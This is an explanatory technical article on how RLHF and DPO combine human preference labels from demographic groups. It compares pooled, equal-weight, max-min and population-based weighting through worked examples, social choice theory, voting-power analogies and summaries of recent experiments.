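# Aggregating human preference labels across demographic groups: equal-weight and max-min rules

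## Preference labels, groups and what pooled training does

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on preference labels. Each label records which of two responses to the same prompt one person, the rater, preferred. Training on many such labels, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes the assistant more likely to give the kind of response that raters choose. It hardly matters whose labels are used if raters agree. But a single assistant cannot satisfy everyone when raters disagree, especially when people of different ages, countries or religions consistently disagree, so the training procedure determines whose preferences the assistant follows.

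A group is a set of raters who share a recorded attribute, such as age band, country or religion. The usual procedure puts every label into one dataset and counts each the same. Under this pooled rule, a group's influence grows with the number of labels it supplies, so the largest group decides most disputes. Researchers have proposed two main alternatives, both of which modify the standard training procedure. The equal-weight rule counts each group the same, whatever its size. The max-min rule takes each option's lowest score in any group and chooses the option for which that score is highest.

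### From labels to a trained assistant

Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, revised up to November 2026, divides the stages after a language model's initial training on text into instruction tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference tuning covers what cannot be checked automatically, mostly style and other qualities that are hard to specify. Professional workforces supply labels for the best-known models, and some companies also ask users to choose between two responses in the product. AI models now produce some of the preference data too, but the companies do not publish how much. Lambert's open questions include who the human raters are, how many people it takes to represent a population, and whether to treat raters' disagreement as noise or signal.

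To get from labels to something trainable, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability of preferring one response to another depend on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 into 0.73 and a difference of 2 into 0.88. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, trace the formula to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Since only differences matter, adding a constant to every reward does not change the probabilities. This is harmless here but causes trouble when scores are compared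 between groups.

A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that produces this one number. Developers fit it by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response the rater preferred and $y_l$ the other one. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over all labels in the dataset. Every label contributes one term of the same size, and no term contains anything about the rater. That average is the pooled rule.

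Next comes the assistant itself, or policy: a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses. Training raises its expected reward while penalising drift from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The optimal policy is $\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so the same reward gap has a larger effect on the policy when $\beta$ is smaller.

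Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned that solution around. If the best policy is a function of the reward, then the reward is also a function of the best policy. It equals $\beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts two rewards. For any policy $\pi$, write $s_\pi(x,y)$ for the part that remains: $\beta$ times the logarithm of the policy's probability for the response divided by the starting model's. Putting $s_\pi$ in place of the reward in the reward-model loss gives direct preference optimisation, or DPO:

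$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\pi(x,y_w) - s_\pi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

DPO trains the assistant directly on the labels, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It averages over the same labels in the same way as reward-model training, so each group has the same influence under both methods.

### Pooling as a weighted average

How much influence is that? Take one prompt and two responses. Let $w_g$ be group $g$'s share of the labels and $p_g$ the probability that a rater from that group prefers $y_1$. Write $\Delta$ for the reward gap between the responses and $\bar p = \sum_g w_g\, p_g$ for the overall proportion of labels that favour $y_1$. The expected loss is then

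$$-\bar p \,\log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - \bar p)\,\log \sigma(-\Delta),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $\sigma(\Delta) = \bar p$. The fitted preference probability is the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write the same kind of average for any influence on labels that the reward model does not receive as input, which they call hidden context. A rater's identity is one such influence.

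Suppose group A supplies 90% of the labels and prefers $y_1$ with probability 0.9, while group B supplies 10% and prefers $y_1$ with probability 0.2. Pooling gives a probability of $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.83$ and a fitted reward gap of $\log(0.83/0.17) = 1.59$. With equal weights the probability is 0.55 and the gap 0.20. Response $y_1$ comes out ahead both times, but the choice of weights still matters because the policy step magnifies gaps, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out. The last three columns below show the ideal solution for a starting model that gives both responses equally often.

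| Weights | Fitted probability | Reward gap | $y_1$ given at $\beta = 1$ | at $\beta = 0.5$ | at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.83 | 1.59 | 83% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| Equal | 0.55 | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% |

At $\beta = 0.1$ the pooled assistant practically never gives the response that group B chooses four times out of five.

The fitted gap of 1.59 matches neither group. Fitted alone, A would have a gap of 2.20 and B a gap of −1.39. The 90:10 average of those two gaps is 1.84, which also differs from the fitted gap. Pooling averages the groups' probabilities, and because the logistic curve flattens out at both ends, this gives a different result from averaging their rewards. The mismatch gets worse with more responses. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot in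 general represent a mixture of several, so one set of scores may not reproduce the mixed population's preferences.

The weights count labels rather than people, so ten raters who each label a hundred pairs count as much as a hundred raters who each label ten. The weights can also vary by subject. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the population's answers as a mixture of its groups' answers, with group shares that depend on the question. In a label dataset, this means that a group with a fair share overall may have almost none on prompts about religious practice, for example. *PAFO* (2026), a proposal for fairer reward models, notes that a model trained on the full mixed dataset tends to learn the majority group's preferences. In the experiments behind MaxMin-RLHF, a max-min training method, pooled reward models failed minority groups.

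When several raters label the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority's verdict, so an 83:17 split enters training as if it were unanimous. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the aggregation rule, because the fit then reflects only how many head-to-head contests each response wins and not the size of the majorities.

Strength of feeling disappears even without that step, because each label counts equally however much the person giving it cares about the answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training suppresses that information. The majority gains a little convenience, while poorer students lose information they needed to judge whether they could afford college.

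Checking the model against pooled data will not reveal the problem either. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two equally large groups prefer an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model predicts 0.2 and 0.8. The model reverses the two groups' preferences but still matches the overall figure of 0.5 exactly.

### More than two responses

With many candidate responses, the pooled fit has to reconcile a whole web of comparisons in one ranking. The ranking it produces, under ideal conditions, is a voting rule from the eighteenth century. Define the Borda score of a response as the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative:

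$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[\bar P(y \succ y')\big],$$

where $\bar P$ is the pooled preference probability and $D$ the distribution from which developers draw responses for comparison. The theorem says that the fitted rewards rank responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores.

In the proof, setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives $\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))]$, so the fitted model must match each response's average win rate, though it need not match any single comparison. The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher reward. The identity goes back to Zermelo. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the ranking result for RLHF, and Shirali and colleagues showed that DPO gives the same order when responses are ranked by the ratio of the trained policy's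 probability to the starting model's.

If each group's share of labels is the same for every pair, the pooled Borda score is again a weighted average of the groups' own Borda scores, so the 90:10 weighting still applies when there are more than two responses. Borda also ranks a compromise that most people find tolerable against most alternatives above a response that some love and others hate. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of users strongly want long summaries, one third strongly want short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium length. Medium wins, although long and short both have a higher average reward.

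The dependence on $D$ is more awkward. In another of their examples, two equally large types of user disagree about $y_1$ and $y_2$, and a third response is available. When the third response makes up 2% of the draws, the fit ranks $y_2$ above $y_1$; at 4% the order reverses. The users' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data doesn't help. They found a similar effect in real survey data, using 5,101 people's answers to a Pew Research Center question on buying electric vehicles to estimate rewards for Republican, Democratic and unaffiliated respondents. The Borda score ranked first an option that was only the second or third preference of each group, and a modest change in $D$ put a different option first.

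The theorem assumes unlimited labels on every pair of responses and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response. A real reward model has limited data and computes all its scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that reward models restricted to a linear form can rank one response below another even when every rater prefers the first. In a small synthetic experiment, however, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores followed the Borda count closely. The Borda result is therefore best read as describing the pooled objective's target, and it does not guarantee how a particular trained model ranks a particular pair.

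### An example with three groups

The rules are easier to compare with a simpler measure than the Borda score. A response's support in a group is the share of that group's raters who prefer it to one fixed baseline response. Groups A, B and C have 800, 150 and 50 raters, each of whom labels every response once against the baseline.

| Response | Support in A (800) | Support in B (150) | Support in C (50) | Pooled | Equal-weight | Lowest group |
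|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | **0.71** | 0.467 | 0.20 |
| R2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | **0.533** | 0.30 |
| R3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.50** |

Pooling selects R1, which 710 of the 1,000 raters support. With the same labels, equal weights select R2 and max-min selects R3.

Switching from R1 to R3 loses 240 supporters in group A and gains 15 each in B and C. Every group splits evenly between R3 and the baseline. Anyone who favours R3, the max-min choice, has to think that raising C's support from 0.20 to 0.50 is worth a net loss of 210 supporters. Pooling selects R1, so its supporters have to accept a response that four out of five people in C like less than the baseline. More labels from the same raters would not settle the matter, because the disagreement is about how to combine the groups' preferences.

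### Why researchers turned to social choice theory

Reward modelling began as a statistical approach that assumed raters report one true reward with some error, so their disagreement is noise that more data would average out. If raters actually have different preferences, more data only gives a more precise estimate of a weighted average of those preferences. Choosing the weights is then a question for social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

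Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF already combines preferences, but in an opaque way that nobody chose on its merits. In their example of 23 voters ranking three options, the winner depends on the voting method. The Borda count puts C first, instant-runoff voting puts A first, and ranked pairs puts B first. An and Du (2026) make the more general point in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that a loss function acts as an implicit aggregation rule.

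Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, the founding result of social choice theory, concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent collective ranking. If such a rule must work for every possible set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two, the only possible rule is dictatorship by one person. RLHF produces numerical rewards, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, as *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) acknowledges. The same position paper still concludes from it that no way of aggregating differing preferences is value-neutral, and the three-group example supports that conclusion without relying on the theorem.

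Social choice theory also supplies the most direct objection to group weighting. Voting rules normally satisfy anonymity, meaning that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. Equal group weights violate anonymity because a ballot from group C counts for more than one from group A. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether democratic voting norms should bind AI developers, and mention experience as one possible reason to weight raters differently. The objection is a weak argument for pooled training, though, because pooling gives extra weight to whoever labels the most pairs.

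### One shared policy or several

All of this assumes that everybody gets the same assistant, but a model could instead answer each group differently. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a model steerable if it can faithfully take on a specified perspective. It distinguishes this from a model that presents the whole range of reasonable answers and from one whose answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. Where steering works, A could get R1 and B could get R2, which would remove much of the conflict. Conitzer and colleagues compare this approach to diners going to different restaurants instead of outvoting the minority.

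Training a separate model for each group is not always possible or wise. Shirali and colleagues point out that a shared policy is necessary when the system cannot tell which type of user it is serving, and may be preferable where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A government that adopts one system for all its citizens also needs a shared policy. Among the drawbacks of personalisation, Halpern and colleagues raise the risk that it narrows what people read and confirms what they already think. The equal-weight and max-min rules are meant for cases where groups share a policy. Separate models would not remove the problem entirely, because raters within a group also disagree. Three in ten of group C's raters prefer R2 to the baseline and seven in ten do not, so training a model for C alone still requires a rule for combining their labels.

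## Giving every group equal weight

The equal-weight rule changes only how much each label counts in the loss. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on a few people in the smallest groups. There is also a serious case for giving equal weight to people rather than groups.

### The calculation

Let $\ell_j$ be the loss on label $j$, from either reward-model training or DPO. Rater $i$ gave $N_i$ labels, group $g$ has $n_g$ raters, and there are $G$ groups, with every rater in exactly one of them. The calculation takes three averages in order:

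1. Average the loss over each rater's own labels.
2. Average those results over the raters in each group.
3. Average the group results over the groups.

Written out,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{equal}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\;\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{labels of } i} \ell_j ,$$

so a single label from rater $i$ in group $g$ has weight $1/(G\, n_g N_i)$.

Averaging within each rater keeps one prolific person from dominating a group's result. If one of group C's 50 raters labels 500 pairs and the other 49 label ten each, then without this step that one person supplies 500 of the group's 990 labels, more than the other 49 combined. Label counts also depend on how researchers build the dataset, since scoring four responses to a prompt yields up to six pairs, while scoring two yields one. The drawback of averaging is that a person who labelled a single pair, perhaps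 carelessly, counts as much as the one who labelled 500.

Averaging within each group removes the effect of group size. In the three-group example, giving all 1,000 raters the same weight would leave group A with 80% of the total. Averaging within groups gives each rater in A 1/2,400 of the total weight, each rater in B 1/450 and each rater in C 1/150, so a rater in C counts 16 times as much as a rater in A.

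The last average can use other weights. If group $g$ has weight $a_g$, and the group weights add up to one, a label's weight becomes $a_g/(n_g N_i)$. Setting $a_g$ to the group's share of raters gives every rater equal weight, while setting it to the group's share of a stated population gives population weighting. Once training averages within raters and groups, these rules differ only in the values of $a_g$.

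Developers can apply the weights by multiplying each label's loss by its weight, or by randomly choosing a group, then a rater from it, then one of that rater's labels. The two methods are equivalent on average unless developers divide each batch's weighted loss by the sum of the weights in that batch, which they often do to keep training steps a steady size. In a batch of one label, the weight then cancels and every label counts equally, as in pooled training. Larger batches reduce this distortion, and sampling avoids it.

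Neither method gives the groups equal influence on each prompt. If group A devotes 10% of its labels to health questions and group C devotes 1%, weighting these two groups equally gives C 1/11, or about 9%, of the influence on health questions. Equal influence on every topic requires separate weights for each topic and enough labels from each group on that topic.

### The cost in precision

Unequal weights waste information. The survey statistician Leslie Kish measured the loss with an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

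$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{9}{\frac{1}{800}+\frac{1}{150}+\frac{1}{50}} \approx 322 .$$

With equal group weights, the 1,000 raters give an estimate about as precise as 322 unweighted raters would. This figure assumes that answers vary by about the same amount in every group, which is roughly true here.

One compromise weights each group by the square root of its size. *EQPO* (2025), a reinforcement-learning method for medical reasoning models, uses this square root and each demographic group's average reward to scale that group's updates. With 100 majority cases for each minority case, the square root alone raises the minority's share of training from about 1% to about 9%. EQPO rewards correct answers and uses no preference labels, but the same weights also work for preference labels.

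| Group weights | Shares of A, B and C | Rater in C relative to rater in A | Effective sample size | Response selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, one vote | 80%, 15%, 5% | 1 | 1,000 | R1 |
| Square root of size | 59%, 26%, 15% | 4 | 755 | R1 |
| Equal | 33%, 33%, 33% | 16 | 322 | R2 |

The lost precision can change which response wins. Under equal weights, R2 beats R1 by 0.067, which is just under two standard errors if a rater's answers about the two responses are independent. When all raters are pooled, R1 leads R2 by 0.11, more than five standard errors. Group C contributes about 71% of the variance in R2's equal-weight score, so a different draw of 50 people from C could plausibly reverse the equal-weight result.

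More raters from C would be the best remedy. Failing that, statisticians have two standard ways to steady estimates for small groups. Shrinkage replaces a group's observed support $\bar p_g$ with a compromise between that figure and the average across groups, $\mu$:

$$\hat p_g = \frac{n_g}{n_g + k}\,\bar p_g + \frac{k}{n_g + k}\,\mu .$$

Here $k$ is the variance of answers within groups divided by the variance of true support between groups. If the variance within groups is 0.2 and true support typically differs between groups by about 0.1 (a variance of 0.01), then $k$ is 20. The estimate for a group of 800 then gives 98% of the weight to that group's own figure, compared with 71% for a group of 50 and 20% for a group of five.

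Shrinkage reduces noise by making small groups look more like the others, which is a drawback when the purpose is to find out how they differ. With $k = 20$, C's estimated support for R1 rises from 0.20 to 0.28. Shrinking towards the pooled figure instead of the average across groups raises it to 0.35, because the pooled figure mostly reflects group A. Shrinkage changes the estimates less when groups disagree sharply. Support for R1 ranges from 0.20 to 0.80, which puts $k$ at about 2 and gives C's own figure 96% of the weight, though three groups are too few to estimate $k$ well.

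Pollsters use a more elaborate method, multilevel regression with poststratification, to estimate opinion in small areas from national samples. The regression predicts a preference from several attributes at once, such as age band, country and religion, and shrinks the adjustment for a category more when there is less data on it. A prediction for older Chilean Catholics can therefore draw on data from other Chileans, other older people and other Catholics. Poststratification then averages the predictions, weighting each by the number of people in the population with that combination of attributes. This also corrects a group's estimate when its raters are, for example, younger than the group as a whole.

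The method needs population counts for combinations of attributes, and these are hard to find in a common form for many countries. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which estimates opinion in 131 countries, therefore multiplies the separate shares for each attribute. This assumes that attributes such as education and religion are unrelated. A reward model can use the same regression idea by adding a group-specific correction to a shared score and penalising large corrections. These techniques give better estimates of what each group prefers, but somebody still has to choose the weights $a_g$, which set how much each group counts.

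### Groups or people

One argument for equal weights is that groups have claims of their own. A religion's followers, for example, have an interest as a community in whether an assistant describes their practices fairly, and on this view a small community's claim is as strong as a large one's. Some political institutions also give groups equal weight regardless of population. Each American state has two senators, and each member country has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly.

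Another argument for equal weights concerns permanent minorities. People who are in the majority on some questions can accept losing on others. But if the same groups divide in the same way on every prompt, the smaller group never gets its way under pooled training. Equal weights raise C's share from 5% to a third, which gives C more influence but doesn't protect it, because A and B together can still outweigh it. Seven in ten of C's raters prefer the baseline to R2, the equal-weight choice.

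Group sizes in a label dataset depend partly on the platform, language and pay used to recruit raters. This is the third argument for equal weights, but it mostly supports population weighting. Suppose group C, one of three groups, supplies 5% of raters and makes up 1% of the population. Population weighting lowers its influence to 1%, while equal weighting raises it to 33%, further from its population share than the original 5%. The argument supports equal weights only when the relevant population is unknown, as with the future users of a new product.

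The argument for population weights is one person, one vote, which is also the basis of the anonymity objection to equal weights. Equal group weights can overturn a majority. For example, a response with support of 0.35 in A and 0.90 in both B and C has an equal-weight score of 0.72, although 540 of the 1,000 raters prefer the baseline. Equal weights also depend on how the groups are defined, because splitting C into two groups would raise its combined share of the weight from a third to a half.

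Weighting groups by population requires first choosing the population, which could be a country's adults, a product's users or everyone the product affects. Given that choice, others can check each group's share. Equal weighting requires the further claim that these particular groups are the ones to which an assistant's developer owes equal treatment. That claim is easier to defend for nations or religious communities than for age bands.

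### Voting weights for unequal states

Political unions face a similar choice when states of different sizes each send one representative to a council. Lionel Penrose gave the classic answer in 1946. If every citizen votes yes or no as if by tossing a fair coin, one person's chance of deciding their state's vote falls with the square root of the state's population. As Maaser and Napel (2007) recount in *Equal Representation in Two tier Voting Systems*, all citizens then have the same chance of deciding the union's choice if each state's power in the council is proportional to the square root of its population. A state's power is the chance that its vote is decisive, which can differ from its nominal weight.

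Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, have a different aim, which is to maximize the total benefit to all citizens. If people in different states vote independently and care roughly equally about the outcome, a state's best weight is its expected surplus, which is how many more of its citizens, on average, are on the side its representative takes than on the other side. In a state that divides 62% to 38%, the surplus is 24% of the population.

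Their smallest example has two countries with one citizen each and a third country with three. Each citizen is equally likely to favour either of two options, gains 1 if that option wins and loses 1 otherwise. Weights proportional to population (1, 1 and 3) let the third country decide every vote, even when its citizens split two to one and both other countries side with its minority. The expected total benefit is 1.5. The best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, because the third country's majority outnumbers its minority by only 1.5 people on average. With those weights any two countries form a majority, as they would with one vote each, and the expected benefit rises to 1.75.

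How the surplus grows with population depends on how much people within a state agree. If they vote independently, the surplus behaves like the gap between heads and tails in $n$ coin tosses, which averages about $0.8\sqrt{n}$. A state of a million people has 100 times the population of a state of 10,000, but its average surplus is only ten times as large, about 800 compared with 80. To allow for agreement, Barberà and Jackson divide each state into blocks whose members all vote the same way, independently of other blocks. If blocks have a fixed size, larger states have more of them and the surplus still grows with the square root of population. If every state has the same number of blocks, the surplus grows in proportion to population.

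The two cases match two real proposals for the EU's Council of Ministers. The Nice Treaty of 2000 gave large countries less than proportional weight, while the constitutional convention of 2003 proposed proportional weights. Which is better depends on how people actually vote. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Don't Work*, examined American and European elections and found that the chance of casting a decisive vote is roughly proportional to $1/n$. The independent-voter model predicts $1/\sqrt{n}$ because it exaggerates how often large electorates have close results. They conclude that proportional weights are "basically fair".

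For the three groups, even the independent-voter case would give a rater in C four times the weight of a rater in A, not 16 times.

A more basic reason for caution is that the theory concerns block votes, in which a state that divides 51% to 49% counts as if it were unanimous. Label training averages shares, so a group divided 60:40 contributes 60:40. Suppose three groups support a response at rates of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.4. A council with one vote per group would reject it by two to one, even though the average support is 0.57. If groups are weighted by population, the average share equals the proportion of all people who favour the response, so the response with the most supporters is selected regardless of how much each group agrees internally.

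The square-root rule corrects for information lost in block voting, so it gives no reason to favour small groups when training uses every label. It would be relevant if a developer first reduced each group's labels to a single majority verdict. Otherwise, the case for equal weights must depend on the claims of groups, discussed above.

### Population weights in practice

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tested population-based weighting on real preference labels. Their method, Democratic Preference Optimization, is modelled on citizens' assemblies, whose organisers draw members by lot within quotas so that the assembly resembles the public. They used 57,750 preference pairs from 1,394 raters in PRISM, a public dataset that records raters' demographics.

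The target population was American adults. Quotas covered ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, with a tolerance of 10% around each target. Each quota applied to a single attribute, so a panel could have the right share of women and the right share of older people without the right share of older women. The largest panel that could satisfy the quotas had 145 members.

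Many different panels can meet the quotas. The algorithm assigns each panel a probability of selection, which gives each rater $i$ a chance $\pi_i$ of serving. It chooses the probabilities to make the lowest $\pi_i$ as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. Raters with identical attributes have the same $\pi_i$. Raters from groups that the pool is short of tend to have a high $\pi_i$, because valid panels need them to fill a quota.

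Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the hard panel they drew one panel and trained only on its members' labels, averaging within each rater first. For the soft panel they kept every rater with a nonzero chance of selection and gave each label a weight proportional to $\pi_i/N_i$. The two are closely related. If $L_i$ is rater $i$'s average loss, the expected hard-panel loss over all possible draws is

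$$\frac{1}{145}\sum_i \pi_i L_i ,$$

which is exactly the soft-panel loss.

They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters by DPO, with 3,538 updates for every version. For comparison, they also trained on the full pool without weights and on a subset marked in PRISM as representative of the United States. They tested the models against a 75-clause constitution for AI behaviour from an earlier project, in which about 1,000 American adults proposed rules and voted on them. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in all, and then ranked the five models' answers to each question five times, in random order. The last column below gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

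| Training data | Pairs | Raters | Average number of rival answers beaten, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 5,737 | 145 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US subset | 9,541 | 230 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 57,750 | 1,394 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 57,750 | 1,394 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the soft panel beat the full pool 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The hard panel beat the full pool 61.8% of the time and the US subset 57.6%. The five models ranked in the same order at all three sizes, and the soft panel's lead over the full pool grew from 0.038 rival answers at the smallest size to 0.076 at the largest.

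The soft panel's small advantage could come from the lottery weights, the averaging within each rater, or both, since the full-pool version had neither. The 52.0% may therefore partly reflect the reduced influence of people who labelled many pairs. The experiment also did not include equal weights for groups.

The hard panel's larger advantage is harder to interpret. It led the soft panel by 0.45 rival answers, six times the soft panel's lead over the full pool. Its expected loss equals the soft-panel loss, so representativeness alone gives no obvious reason for so large a gap. Sana and colleagues trained on a single draw, which may have been lucky.

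Dataset size is another possible explanation. With the number of updates fixed, the hard-panel model went through its pairs about 20 times and the full-pool model only twice. Among the trained models, those with less data ranked higher. Sana and colleagues partly tested this explanation by stopping the two small-data models early, once their parameters had moved about as far as the full-pool model's. The ranking stayed the same with slightly smaller gaps, but the hard-panel model still saw each pair about 12 times. A panel of 145 raters drawn without quotas would separate the effect of representativeness from that of a small dataset, but none of the five models used one.

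The panel matched American proportions on traits such as age and religion, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States, and 27 were in the United Kingdom. If British and American retirees want different things from an assistant, the quotas hide the difference.

Finally, the judge was a language model that had also written the questions. Its repeated rankings agreed well with each other, but this doesn't show that American adults would rank the answers the same way. The longer answer won 53.7% of pairwise comparisons, a slightly bigger edge than the soft panel had over the full pool. The experiment is decent evidence that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that population weights caused the improvement.

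### Experiments with equal group weights

Direct tests of equal weights are recent, and they use survey answers instead of preference labels. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) trained three small models to predict how people would answer multiple-choice opinion questions. A separate predictor for each group estimated the share of people choosing each answer, and a model earned a higher reward from that group the closer its own shares came to those estimates. The groups were countries in one set of runs and American demographic groups in another.

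They combined the groups' rewards in three ways. The first was a plain average, which applies the equal-weight rule to rewards instead of losses. The second was a max-min rule, which uses the lowest reward of any group. The third was an adaptive scheme that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. The figures below are for countries, and 1 means a perfect match.

| Model | Measure | Equal average | Max-min | Adaptive |
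|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | Mean over countries | 0.839 | 0.834 | 0.861 |
| | Lowest country | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | Mean over countries | 0.826 | 0.826 | 0.848 |
| | Lowest country | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | Mean over countries | 0.726 | 0.810 | 0.824 |
| | Lowest country | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |

For the two larger models, equal averaging and max-min were practically tied, even for the lowest-scoring country, which max-min is meant to help. For the smallest model, equal averaging did no better than the supervised training that came before it.

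The methods differed more clearly on a harder task, ranking the answers by popularity. Equal averaging raised Gemma's mean score slightly, from the original model's 0.461 to 0.469, but its lowest country score fell from 0.434 to 0.359. One country can therefore end up worse off even when every group counts equally in the average. The lowest country score was 0.420 with max-min and 0.461 with the adaptive scheme.

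Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, found mostly small differences between the rules on one model. When they rewarded the model for predicting answer shares close to the target shares, the average distance was 0.05 and the worst country's was 0.06 under all three rules. They suggested that these survey questions may be unusually easy to reconcile across countries. Neither study included population weights. The supervised baseline learned only the most common answer to each question, so its weights are not the only way it differs from the equal average.

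Wu and colleagues compared equal and population weights in a method that involves no preference training. Given a survey question and a country, their system lists demographic groups and has a language model write several perspectives for each. It then predicts answers from every perspective and averages them within each group. The researchers combined the groups in different ways and measured the distance to the country's real answers, over 28,763 combinations of country and question.

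Equal weights came closest overall to the opinion of the whole country, by a very small margin. With Qwen2.5 as the predicting model, for example, the distance was 0.268 with equal weights and 0.275 with population weights, and the gap was below 0.01 for every model. This is surprising because accurate group predictions combined with accurate population weights should give the right answer. Wu and colleagues found that predictions tended to be worse for groups with larger population weights, so equal weighting reduced the influence of the bigger errors. This finding concerns prediction error and has no bearing on what groups deserve, and Wu and colleagues say that equal weighting is not a universal fairness rule.

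They also tried weights that favour small groups, but the results nearly matched those from equal weights, usually to within 0.001, because the weights themselves barely differed. Each group's weight was proportional to one minus its population share, and there were about 32 groups per question, so a group with 10% of the population got a weight of 2.9%, compared with 3.1% under equal weights.

None of these experiments compares pooled, population and equal weights while holding the model, the preference labels and everything else fixed. Such a test would be easy to run, since it needs only a dataset with rater demographics and a change of weights. Until someone runs it, the arithmetic is a better guide to equal weights than the experiments.

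### Weights inside a minority's own labels

Some researchers train a separate reward model for a minority, which removes the contest between groups but leaves the question of which labels to trust. *PAFO* starts from a model trained on everyone's labels and continues training it on the minority's. *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* also starts from a general model and trains one version for each of seven countries in PRISM, among them Chile, Israel and South Africa. It then weights each country's labels by how strongly the general model disagrees with them:

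$$W = \min\big(e^{\,r_0(x,y_w) - r_0(x,y_l)},\; 1\big),$$

where $r_0$ is the general model's reward. A label that agrees with the general model has full weight. If the general model puts the rejected response ahead by 2 points, the label's weight falls to 0.14. A second version first discards the labels that agree with the general model, about two thirds of them, and applies the weights to the rest.

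The formula is meant to keep extreme or mistaken labels from dominating a small dataset. One example it marks as extreme is a response about cheesecake that breaks off into computer code. But a label may conflict with the general model either because it is a mistake or because it reflects a real difference in values, and the formula reduces its weight in both cases.

Starting from one general model, ordinary training on a country's own data correctly predicted an average of 62.1% of all the country's test labels, and discarding plus weighting predicted 62.7%. Starting from another model, the best version reached 63.0%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training. These average gains are small, although Mexico's figure rose from 60.9% to 67.7% with the first model.

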